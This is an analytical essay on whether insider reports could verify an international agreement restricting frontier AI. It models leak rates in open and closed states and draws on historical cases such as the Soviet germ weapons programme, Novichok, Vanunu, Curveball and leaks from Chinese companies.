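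Even carefully chosen staff on a secret project might report it because, as the draft treaty points out, they may fear what they are building. That fear could raise p in both kinds of state, since an engineer who thinks a training run endangers her family has a motive to report that does not depend on liking the rival. It would raise p much less for a breach that seems technical, such as exceeding a chip limit by a tenth.

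Some violations need rare skills, which limits the choice of accomplices. A state would probably need specialists in hardware security to defeat monitoring built into chips. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has an estimated 100 to 200 such researchers, counting graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has 200 or more. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might identify most of the leading ones and give each an opportunity to report. Secretly altering a chip's design would add more witnesses. Another interviewee said that such a change normally needs several layers of approval and that many people at the manufacturer would know about it.

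Someone who turns down a job on a secret project may have learned enough to report it, so N should also include people who refused. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes exploiting recruitment through sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters to catch researchers willing to join a covert project. Researchers would then have reason to distrust genuine offers. This could work well against a company acting without its government's knowledge. It would work badly against a closed state that runs the project itself, because its police would be unlikely to run stings against their own government's project, and foreign investigators who tried would risk arrest.

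### False reports

The calculation so far assumes that only real violations produce reports. Suppose an innocent project in an open state also has a 10 per cent chance each year of attracting a false report that inspectors initially believe. If inspectors start out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance of a violation, a report from the open state's 287 insiders would raise that to about 70 per cent. That would justify an investigation, but not a public accusation.

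In a closed state, real reports are so rare that even a few false ones can outnumber them. If an innocent project there has a 5 per cent chance of attracting a convincing false report, a report would mean only about a 40 per cent chance of cheating. Inspectors would get fewer reports from the closed state and have less reason to trust each one. False reports hardly affect what inspectors can infer from silence. In the open state, the estimated chance of cheating after a year without reports would be about 1.5 per cent instead of 1.4.

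### When AI does the work

Automation would shrink N, the number of people who know about a violation, in both kinds of state. If only 10 people know, the chance of a report is about 10 per cent in the open state and 0.5 per cent in the closed one. The gap shrinks from 81 percentage points to 9, but only because a report becomes unlikely in both states, so the smaller gap doesn't help a critic who wants China's violations caught.

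The people who remain may also be less likely to talk, in which case p would fall as well as N. A company that automates its engineering keeps its senior managers, who gave the orders and own the most shares, and loses the junior staff who might have objected.

Automation would help hide prohibited research more than it would help hide a secret data centre, because people still have to build and supply the data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that such research uses relatively few chips, and that chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. It says AI research seems harder to detect than the activities that past agreements restricted.

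AI engineers trained to report violations, an idea from Baker and colleagues, would not necessarily replace the lost witnesses. A thousand copies of one model share the same training and would probably respond to the same evidence in the same way. In the formula, they would count as closer to one witness than to a thousand, and a cheating state could stop them all from reporting by retraining that one model.

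### Grimes's estimate of how often people talk

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is the best-known attempt to estimate p. Grimes examined whether thousands of people could have faked the Moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer. His model resembles the one above, but his p is the chance that one person exposes the secret in a year, deliberately or by accident, and the risk accumulates over time.

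Grimes took three American scandals that insiders had exposed, and assumed that each had reached at least a 50 per cent chance of exposure by the time it came out. From the number of people and the years of secrecy he could then calculate a minimum p:

| Scandal | People counted | Years of secrecy | Minimum p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
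| Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.02% |

At the first rate, 4.09 in a million, Grimes calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5 per cent risk of exposure. A group of 287 could stay below that risk for more than 40 years. His paper is usually cited to show that large conspiracies fail, but it also implies that, at this rate, insiders would be unlikely to expose a small one. Even his highest rate is only about half the value of p used above for the closed state, and one-fortieth of the value for the open one.

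These rates are probably too low for a project in which everyone counted knows the secret. Grimes used large headcounts to favour the conspirators. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the agency's entire staff, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the programme. In the FBI case, 28 agents did the discredited hair analysis. Counting only them, by Grimes's method, gives a p of about 0.44 per cent a year. That count probably leaves out Frederic Whitehurst, the FBI scientist who exposed the wrongdoing and had not taken part in it.

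For a group of 287 people, the chance of a report within a year is about 0.1 per cent at Grimes's lowest rate, 7 per cent at his highest and 72 per cent at the rate based on the 28-person headcount. The choice of whom to count affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

Hagen, a philosopher, criticises both the headcounts and the choice of cases. The sample excludes secrets that never came out, which would make the estimated leak rate too high. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought his generous assumptions outweighed it. An article in Little Atoms argues instead that the rate is absurdly low, given how much people gossip. Both criticisms could be right, since nobody knows how many secrets stay hidden or how many people know them.

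The cases also fit the model poorly. Researchers published the Tuskegee study's results in medical journals, so outsiders could have read about it long before the scandal. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, so the six years of secrecy reflect the FBI's failure to listen to him at least as much as its staff's silence. Under an agreement, a direct line to an outside inspector might have shortened that delay considerably.

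The original equation was also wrong for groups that change in size, and it implied that the chance of a secret having come out could fall as the conspirators died. Grimes corrected this in *Correction* (2016) and said his conclusions, which assumed a constant group, still held. Even the corrected formula caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, so a secret shared by a million people would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting the first year at his lowest leak rate. If people leaked independently, the chance would be less than 2 per cent. The cap makes little difference for small groups. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), took its leak rate from the 2016 estimate, so it adds no new evidence about how often people talk.

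All three scandals Grimes used happened in the United States. They give a very rough idea of p in an open state, but the size of the asymmetry depends on how much lower p is in a closed state, and Grimes had no cases from closed states.

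## What insiders revealed about past weapons programmes, open and closed

For about two decades the Soviet Union, a closed state, ran a germ weapons programme that was banned by treaty. It employed tens of thousands of people and was larger than any of Grimes's American cases. In the late 1990s American officials secretly ran much smaller germ projects, and some of them worried that these broke the same treaty. Comparing the two is probably the best available test of the claim that closed states keep their secrets and open states do not, though not a very clean one.

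### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since March 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons, but it has no provisions for checking that they comply. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the Soviet decision to build a new generation of germ weapons to between 1969 and 1971, so the leadership was planning to break the treaty before it signed. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

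The usual figures for the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme come from one man, Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy director. In testimony to Congress, Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, said he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees at 40 facilities and that over 60,000 people worked on the whole programme. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the audit office of Congress, also gives 60,000, but the auditors got the number from Alibek. They had a separate estimate from an official at a Moscow centre that paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research. The official thought there might be 5,000 senior scientists with dangerous expertise and another 10,000 people with relevant skills.

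Far fewer people officially knew the purpose of the Soviet biological weapons programme than worked in it. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with 4,200 staff, about 30 held the special clearance for the offensive programme. The others heard a cover story about civilian research or vaccines, although many must have guessed the truth. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, said that for a long time he did not realise his work violated the Biological Weapons Convention, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). If so, even a director could lack the information needed to recognise a violation.

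The KGB, the Soviet security service, also gave scientists a reason to stay quiet. Former staff told Zilinskas and a co-author in interviews that they had all attended briefings where KGB officers said the United States was doing the same research. Some found this crude, but a scientist who believed it would have thought he was defending his country against a country that was cheating. Alibek resigned his army commission after he visited American facilities in December 1991 and saw no sign of an offensive programme.

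### Ten years of argument about Sverdlovsk

The first serious leak followed an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. About six months later, a Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany carried a brief report. American intelligence documents published by Wampler and Blanton (2001) in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* show that once analysts had a place and a date, they went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the Soviet defence minister.

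A closed state had therefore failed to keep a major accident secret for even a year. But the evidence did not settle what the accident was. Moscow blamed tainted meat. The CIA consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, who doubted the agency's explanation because most of the reports were second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time noticed nothing unusual. Some émigré reports also greatly overstated the number of deaths, putting it at around a thousand.

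Meselson told the Senate as late as 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. He changed his mind after the new Russian government let him take a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. His team's 1994 paper in *Science*, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military facility. It appeared 15 years after the first deaths. The American government had strongly suspected the facility, but it had only rumours and satellites to rely on, and a competent and well-informed scientist could still reject its suspicion.

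### What Pasechnik's defection achieved

Pasechnik defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) gives the date as late October, and The Spectator (1993) also places his arrival late in the year, so Zilinskas's date of March is probably a slip. Pasechnik described a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

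The British and American governments kept Pasechnik's disclosures to themselves. Bush did not mention them when he met Gorbachev at Malta in early December 1989. The British and American ambassadors quietly delivered a formal protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990, more than six months after the defection. Pasechnik's name did not appear in the British press until January 1993. The two governments were discreet because Gorbachev was losing power at home and they did not want to weaken him. As a result, two open states helped a closed state keep its secret from the public and from the other members of the treaty.

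The Soviet documents that Hoffman published show how Moscow reacted. The day after the protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Gorbachev an account that left out a good deal. In August, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious.

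Shevardnadze had behaved differently over the Krasnoyarsk radar. In October 1989, the month of Pasechnik's defection, he publicly admitted that the radar broke the treaty on missile defences. Tsypkin (1990), in *Glasnost and Secrecy in the Soviet Military*, points out that such admissions came only from civilian officials and that the military resisted this one. The radar was presumably easier to admit to because American satellites had photographed it, while only a defector had described the laboratories.

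Boris Yeltsin admitted the germ programme to Bush in February 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and a little over two years after Pasechnik defected. Yeltsin had personal reasons to care, as he had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and believed that the KGB and the army had lied to him about it. Alibek defected that autumn, after the admission. He told The Independent that the KGB had wanted to talk to him and that someone had been following him. His account corroborated Pasechnik's, which Western officials had at first treated with caution.

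Insiders can be much less reliable outside their own area. Alibek's testimony about Biopreparat is credible because he helped run it. He also told Congress that an outbreak of tularemia among German troops in 1942, eight years before he was born, was very likely a Soviet attack. Some historians of the programme reject this claim.

Both defectors escaped punishment by leaving. Pasechnik's relatives joined him in stages during the 1990s. He worked at a public health laboratory near Salisbury and died in November 2001, aged 64, after a stroke. The authorities ruled that he died of natural causes, but Inquirer's *UK poisonings leave Soviet defector’s family in fear* (2018) reports that his son wants an investigation.

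### A leak rate for a closed state

Grimes's method gives a rough leak rate for this programme if we assume, as he did in his cases, that the chance of exposure had reached 50 per cent when Pasechnik defected. The treaty had then been in force for 14 years and seven months. The rate depends on how many people knew, and the last column below applies it to the earlier example of 287 informed people.

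| Who counts as knowing | People | Chance that one person reports in a year | Chance of a report in a year from 287 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole staff | 60,000 | 0.00008% | 0.02% |
| Senior scientists | 5,000 | 0.001% | 0.3% |
| Staff cleared for the offensive work | 430 | 0.01% | 3% |

The figure of 430 rests on a guess that the rest of the programme cleared people as sparingly as Vector did. Still, every row is well below the earlier model's 13 per cent for a closed state, which suggests that the model set each insider's chance of reporting at least four times too high.

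The gap between open and closed states looks smaller than the model assumed, though. The rate for the entire Soviet staff is about a fifth of Grimes's rate for PRISM, which also counted a whole workforce. The model assumed that insiders in a closed state were 20 times less likely to report. The Soviet and PRISM rates each rest on a single leak, so either could easily be several times too high or too low. The Soviet workforce was probably smaller in the 1970s, which would raise its rate. Soviet scientists also had no inspectorate to contact, but it is hard to say whether one would have helped, since the KGB controlled their communications.

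### The American germ projects

Miller, Engelberg and Broad disclosed three American projects in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (New York Times, 4 September 2001). In the first, called Clear Vision and begun in 1997, the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The model had no fuse and could not have worked as a weapon. In the second, Pentagon experts built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from parts anyone could buy and ran it with harmless microbes. In the third, the Pentagon was planning to engineer a more potent strain of anthrax to test the vaccine it gave to soldiers.

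These projects were clearly tiny next to Biopreparat, though the article has no figures for staff or budgets. The oldest had stayed secret for about four years. The reporters relied on unnamed officials from the Clinton and Bush administrations, some of whom had worried at the time that the work violated the treaty. No official is known to have been punished for speaking to them.

The disclosure was partly a leak, but at least part of the government seems to have cooperated once the story was coming out. In the transcript of a Pentagon briefing reproduced in FAS's *September 2001 News* (2001), a reporter mentions that the Times and ABC News had been given a tour of the Nevada laboratory. According to RFE/RL (2001), the White House acknowledged the research on the day the article appeared and said that it was purely defensive.

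American officials disagreed about whether the projects were violations. The convention allows defensive research without defining it. Lawyers at the CIA and the White House had approved the model bomb, while a State Department official argued that the ban on developing weapons covered even a partial weapon. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, called the secret research "foolish, but not illegal". Biopreparat's work was clearly a violation, because it was filling stockpiles.

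Other governments hardly reacted. Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, found that European states stayed silent, even though the news came weeks after the United States rejected an inspection protocol for the treaty. One European official complained privately that other countries would find it easier to pass off suspicious work as defence. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the article and probably drew attention away from the story.

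In both countries, secrecy also kept information from the head of government. Officials told Miller and colleagues that Clinton never received a briefing on the projects and that the Pentagon did not report the Nevada factory to the White House, but the CIA's spokesman said his agency had briefed the National Security Council's staff and the relevant committees in Congress. Gorbachev depended on Zaikov's selective letter, and Yeltsin complained publicly that some of his experts had tried to keep the truth from him. A government may therefore learn about its own conduct from an insider's report, which gives even the inspected party a reason to want one.

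The comparison partly supports the claim about open and closed states. An American secret that involved few people came out much sooner than a Soviet one that involved thousands. But the American officials were describing work that their own lawyers had approved, so they had less to fear than someone exposing an illegal arsenal. Officials are also more willing to talk about a policy dispute than about a crime they took part in.

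### Two insiders who went to the press

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet nerve agents. One of his jobs was to make sure that foreign intelligence services could not detect traces of its work. His first article, published in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991, attracted little attention. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, wrote in *Moscow News* that the institute had developed a new class of nerve agents, now known as Novichoks. The Soviet government had announced in 1987 that it had stopped making chemical weapons, and Russia was about to sign a treaty banning them.

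The security service arrested Mirzayanov in October 1992, and prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets. They dropped the case in March 1994, and he later moved to the United States. The charge suggested that his account was true, because a story about an imaginary weapon would not have been a state secret. *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (2016) quotes a contemporary who drew much the same conclusion. It also describes Vladimir Uglev, a leading designer of the weapons, who came forward in early 1993. Uglev sat on the council of the closed city where he worked, and he relied on his immunity as an elected official to write about the weapons.

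Work on the new agents had begun in the early 1970s, so the secret had lasted about 20 years. There is no reliable public figure for how many people knew it. Physical confirmation took another quarter of a century. British scientists identified a Novichok as the poison used on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in Salisbury in March 2018. The international body that enforces the chemical weapons treaty confirmed their findings, but it did not add the agents to the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals until 2019. Until then, inspectors had a credible account from an insider but worked from lists that did not name the chemicals he had described.

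Mordechai Vanunu's case shows that a democracy can punish an insider more harshly than post-Soviet Russia punished Mirzayanov. Vanunu was a technician at Dimona, Israel's nuclear centre, from 1976 to 1985. Dimona employed about 2,700 people, but only about 150 could enter the underground plant where he worked. He took some 60 photographs there and gave them to the Sunday Times in London, which had nuclear scientists question him before it published his story on 5 October 1986.

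By then Israeli agents had captured him. A woman working for Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, had persuaded him to fly from London to Rome, where her colleagues drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage in 1988 and sentenced him to 18 years. He served the full term, more than 11 years of it in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004 the government forbade him to leave the country.

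Foreign governments had suspected for years that Israel had nuclear weapons, so Vanunu mostly changed estimates of how many it had. From his account of plutonium production, the Sunday Times's experts inferred an arsenal of 100 to 200 warheads, several times larger than most earlier estimates. Researchers now usually put it at about 90, which suggests that the experts' estimate was too high. Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu did not expose a breach of it.

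| Programme | Secrecy before a detailed insider account | From that account to official confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons | About 18 years | Just over two years |
| American germ projects | Up to four years | Same day |
| Soviet nerve agents | About 20 years | Russia still denies it |
| Israeli nuclear arsenal | About 20 years | Israel still neither confirms nor denies it |

Israel kept its secret as long as the Soviet Union kept either of its two secrets, even though Israel had elections, independent courts and an argumentative press. Military censors and a tightly restricted site seem to have mattered more. This is roughly what one should expect if openness varies within a country, and it counts against the assumption that a classified American AI project would leak just because America is a democracy.

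The Soviet and Russian insiders Pasechnik, Mirzayanov, Alibek and Uglev also all came forward between 1989 and 1993, when the Soviet state was collapsing or had just collapsed. Before that, the programmes had run for most of two decades without a comparable account reaching the public. China today looks much more like the Soviet Union of 1979 than that of 1991, so the earlier period is probably the better guide to whether Chinese insiders would come forward.

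### Sources who are disputed or false

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Construction had begun a year or two earlier. If the group learned of the site from people inside Iran, as it said, this would be one of the fastest insider disclosures on record from a closed state.

Others doubt that story. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported in 2012 that Mohamed ElBaradei, who had led the International Atomic Energy Agency, had heard that Mossad supplied the information. American intelligence may already have been watching the site. An intelligence service might well prefer to publish through exiles to hide its own satellites and agents. Some of the insiders credited with exposing closed states may therefore never have existed.

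Whoever the source was, the group's announcement wrongly described Natanz as a plant for making reactor fuel. In December 2002, the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, used satellite images to identify it as a probable uranium enrichment plant. ElBaradei visited in February 2003, six months after the announcement, and his inspectors found a working set of more than 100 centrifuges. Iran argued that it had not yet been obliged to declare the plant, because its agreement with the agency required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But the visit led inspectors to other activities that Iran should have reported, including a uranium import in 1991.

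"Curveball" was the code name of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who asked for asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that he had helped build germ-weapons laboratories on lorries. The Germans questioned him until September 2001 and passed almost 100 reports to the United States, but did not let American officers interview him. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented Curveball's claims to the UN Security Council as eyewitness testimony.

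His reports were false. UN inspectors, who were also interviewing Iraqi scientists at the time, went to a site he had named and found no sign of the lorries. The United States invaded Iraq the following month. The CIA first questioned him in person in March 2004 and soon withdrew his reports. He admitted in a 2011 newspaper interview that he had made the story up to bring down Saddam Hussein's government.

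Iraq had run a germ weapons programme before the 1991 war, and Miller and colleagues note that its full extent became clear only after Iraqi officials defected. That history made a later false story about Iraq's weapons easier to believe, and because Iraq had lied so often, its denials counted for little. Honest denials from a closed state are hard to recognise, so a fabricator's claims about it can do more damage than claims about a country where reporters could visit the site.

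Governments can also plant false insiders. From about 1965 until mid-1971, American agencies used double agents to mislead Moscow about American germ weapons. After Nixon renounced such weapons in November 1969, the double agents told Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. No trace of this claim has turned up in the available papers of the Soviet leadership, so it may have had no effect. But making it while negotiating a ban was reckless, and Soviet officials did decide to expand their own programme in those years.

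### What China has suppressed

The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported in May 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between the last weeks of 2010 and the end of 2012. Former American officials told the paper that at least a dozen of them died and that the authorities shot one in front of his colleagues in the courtyard of a government building. China has not confirmed the figures.

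These people were spies, so we can infer little directly from their fate about an engineer who reports a violation to an inspector. But the case does show that at least 18 people placed to know something useful had been willing to talk to a foreign government. China reduced the flow of information by finding them, and news of the killing in the courtyard would have reached many others who had not yet decided whether to speak.

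Investigators suspected both a flaw in the system that the CIA used to communicate with its sources and a traitor on the American side. Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give defence information to China and received a 19-year sentence, although prosecutors did not publicly link him to the deaths. An inspectorate would face the same danger. Even if it promised a Chinese engineer anonymity in good faith, faulty software or an employee in debt could expose her identity.

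Some apparent insiders may have been working for Beijing. In 1995 a man approached the CIA with a secret Chinese document that contained design details of an American nuclear warhead. A congressional committee reported in 1999 that the CIA had concluded that Chinese intelligence sent him. The design details were nonetheless genuine. Nobody has convincingly explained why China would reveal its own espionage, and the case would make any later volunteer harder to trust.

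No Chinese insider is publicly known to have exposed a secret weapons programme the way Pasechnik did. In 2021, American researchers used commercial satellite images to find large new fields of missile silos that China was building in its western deserts.

### What leaks from Chinese companies say about state secrets

Chinese technology companies have been less successful at keeping people quiet. In 2025 a research group called HonestAGI argued that Huawei had not trained one of its Pangu models independently, according to AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025). The group found a correlation of 0.927 between the model's internal parameters and those of a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, when similar models usually score no higher than 0.7. Huawei said that it had referred to open-source code, as is common practice.

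The self-described Huawei insider then posted an anonymous account on the code-sharing site GitHub, alleging that one of the company's laboratories had repeatedly passed off competitors' trained models as its own and had tried to remove the traces by training on poor data. The writer contrasted this laboratory with another team that had laboriously trained large models from scratch on Huawei's own chips.

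If the account is genuine, it shows that at least one Chinese engineer was willing to describe internal deception in technical detail on a public foreign platform. But the engineer was complaining out of a wish for Huawei's chips to match Nvidia's and resentment of colleagues who cut corners, and the victim was another Chinese company. An engineer with that motive might be proud to work on a state project and might refuse to tell a foreign inspector about it. Outsiders had also found the statistical evidence first, so the account mainly explained something that was already suspected.

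A leak from the Shanghai company i-Soon bears more directly on state secrets. In February 2024 someone uploaded more than 500 of its files to GitHub, including contracts, product manuals and employees' chats. The files showed that i-Soon hacked foreign governments for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. Two employees confirmed to the Associated Press that the leak was real. In March 2025 the United States charged eight of the company's staff and two Chinese police officers. The leaker remains unknown and may have been an employee, a competitor or a foreign hacker.

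State documents leak too. In 2019 the New York Times published parts of more than 400 pages of internal papers on the mass detention of Muslims in Xinjiang. The newspaper said they came from a member of the Chinese political establishment who hoped the disclosure would stop the leadership from escaping blame. Satellite images and former detainees had already revealed the camps, but the documents added the orders and the names of the people who gave them, which satellite images could not show.

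Commercial leaks are probably relevant to an AI agreement, because Chinese companies develop most of the country's frontier AI. They suggest that a company would struggle to hide a large breach from everyone, and that a state would take a risk by giving secret work to poorly paid contractors. They are much weaker evidence about a project inside a military institute, where staff have passed loyalty checks and no rival firm stands to gain from embarrassing them.

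### The programmes missing from the record

Hagen's complaint about Grimes's sample also applies to this history, because every case above is a secret that came out. No one can directly count the programmes that never leaked.

Closed states probably account for more of the missing cases. American archives release many secret papers after some decades, and courts and congressional inquiries force the release of others. Soviet documents on the germ programme became available mainly because an official, Vitaly Katayev, kept copies that ended up at Stanford University after the Soviet Union fell. If it had survived, the public might still know only about Pasechnik's claims and Moscow's denials. The real difference in exposure between open and closed states could therefore easily be larger than the known cases suggest.

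Some successful reports are also missing from the public record, because intelligence services rarely publish what their sources tell them. FAS, for example, mentions other defectors from the Soviet programme whose names remain secret. A closed state may therefore have many more insiders who talk than the record shows. Their reports would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether its rival is complying, though little to the public.

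A partial remedy is to check whether insiders had already exposed programmes that came to light by some other route. South Africa built six nuclear bombs under apartheid and dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Foreign governments had suspected a programme since 1977, when satellites photographed a test site in the Kalahari desert, but the public learned how many bombs there had been only when President F. W. de Klerk announced the number in March 1993. None of the people who built them had told the press, even though South Africa then had courts, newspapers and elections for its white minority.

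The same gap exists within the Soviet germ programme. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes that worked under civilian cover. Almost everything known about the programme comes from the civilian side. Zilinskas writes that none of the military officers and officials who ran it has ever spoken or written about it, except to deny that it existed or that its purpose was offensive. Outsiders know about their work mostly from civilian scientists who heard about it from military colleagues, sometimes in relaxed moments. A government that had studied this history would run its secret AI project through the military and exclude civilians.

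## What an open state loses and gains by being easier to observe

The United States would find it harder than China to hide a large AI project, at least while private companies do most American frontier work. This is partly a disadvantage, as critics of an agreement argue, but a government that is easy to observe can also persuade its rival that it is complying, which is valuable if the alternative is a race.

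### Keeping a promise that the other side may break

A compliant government that is easier to observe loses only the option of cheating later. That option matters most when the government suspects its rival of cheating but has no proof. A closed state could then quietly start a project as insurance. An American project would probably become public, and the United States would look like the first to break the agreement. The loss is real but fairly narrow, because a government with good evidence of cheating could withdraw from the agreement.

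The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute critical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to accuse opponents of violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. This is too sweeping, since Washington did accuse Moscow over the Krasnoyarsk radar. But to the extent that it is true, the main problem is Washington's reluctance to act rather than its openness, because Washington might do nothing even if a Chinese engineer reported a violation.

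Openness doesn't guarantee compliance either. Allan Krass compared the two superpowers in *The politics of verification* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 1985) and saw no logical connection between how tightly a state controls information and how faithfully it keeps agreements. A centralised government may even find it easier to carry out an agreement its leader has signed, because independent officials and politicians have less chance to undermine it.

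### Why access that reassures a rival can also help it

Losing lawful secrets is more serious, and it can happen even to a compliant state. Arms races are expensive, and a state could always prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. The central argument of *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) is that states refuse because the same access would reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war or a renewed arms race.

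In their model, one state may try to arm in secret while another watches. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. S is the surplus, the total that both sides save by avoiding a race or a war, and G is what the cheat would gain from the new arms, compared with being caught and punished. Leaving out the discount for delay, an agreement can prevent cheating only if:

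[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the largest reward the agreement can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheating state loses it. The right side is the expected profit from an attempt. Suppose an attempt costs almost nothing and has a 10 per cent chance of success in a year. τ must then be at least 11 per cent if G is twice S, and at least 44 per cent if G is five times S. The earlier estimate of a 13 per cent chance of a report from a closed state's insiders would be just enough in the first case and far too low in the second.

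Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. They also describe a maximum, the security requirement, above which the watching state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. If the maximum is lower than the minimum, no level of access meets both requirements and the two sides make no deal.

Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections, especially of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that protected him. That office was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to want access. But Saddam had reason to fear letting them in, because the United States was trying to organise his overthrow and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials read his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

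The negotiations on intermediate-range missiles show how to ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology and radar. The eventual treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

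Coe and Vaynman expect an open state to lose less from inspections. If the press already reports on a country's economy and armed forces, and civilian firms own the relevant sites, inspectors will find few other secrets. American behaviour only partly fits this. Krass cites a count in which 20 of 22 American verification proposals included intrusive monitoring, against 6 of 9 Soviet ones, but he suspects that the United States made some of its proposals expecting the Soviet Union to refuse. William Colby, a former CIA director, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would want Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

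The sensitivity of a site therefore seems to matter more than the openness of the country. This is bad news for AI companies, because a frontier laboratory's training methods may be among its country's most valuable strategic secrets, even if the laboratory is a civilian firm in a country with a free press.

The trade-off only partly explains why negotiations fail. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal before it is useful to ask how to enforce it.

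### What an insider's report gives away

A sensor at a factory gate can check a single fact about each missile, but an engineer who reports a training run may have to explain how the run works before anyone believes her, and the inspector can then ask what else her company is doing.

Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare AI training runs above a set amount of computation. Monitors could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Daley therefore wants monitoring to have "filterability", meaning that the system separates evidence about compliance from everything else and the inspected party can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He considers it unproven that chip monitoring can do this against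 a hostile state.

Daley is writing about instruments, and an insider's report would do much worse by his standard because the inspected party cannot check what an anonymous engineer said and may not even know that she spoke. The confidentiality that protects her from retaliation also prevents her government from finding out which secrets it has lost. An inspectorate could reduce the damage by limiting a first report to a few fixed questions, such as where and when the alleged violation happened and which rule it broke. But it would often need more detail to tell a violation from a misunderstanding.

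Even revealing a site's location can be dangerous. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each superpower's aircraft could photograph the other's territory. Krass accepts that American leaders feared a surprise attack and wanted reassurance. But the United States also had enough weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces. Its war plans mainly lacked good information about where those forces were, and the photographs would have provided it. A report that reveals an undeclared data centre could likewise help a rival to sabotage or bomb it.

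Insiders may still reveal less in total than monitoring devices would, because insiders report only when they suspect something, while the devices would record every declared site continuously. Daley warns that a rival could combine such records with satellite images, hiring patterns and power use, then store them and analyse them again with better AI. A few indiscreet engineers might do a country less harm than that, though it would depend heavily on which engineers they were.

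### Looking worse than a state that cheats more

An open state's public record can also make it look less honest than it is. Suppose an open state and a closed state each have 100 large AI projects, and 5 of the open state's projects and 20 of the closed state's break the agreement. The table uses the illustrative yearly chances of true and false reports given earlier.

| | Open state | Closed state |
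|---|---|---|
| Projects that break the agreement | 5 | 20 |
| Violations that insiders report | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Innocent projects that attract a convincing false report | 9.5 | 4 |
| Apparent violations | 14 | 7 |

The open state appears to cheat twice as often as the authoritarian state, although it actually cheats a quarter as often. A rival that knew the reporting rates could correct for them, but nobody has measured them, and a rival looking for a grievance would have little reason to try. Investigations would clear most of the innocent projects, but Krass thinks even a resolved accusation leaves some suspicion when the two sides already distrust each other.

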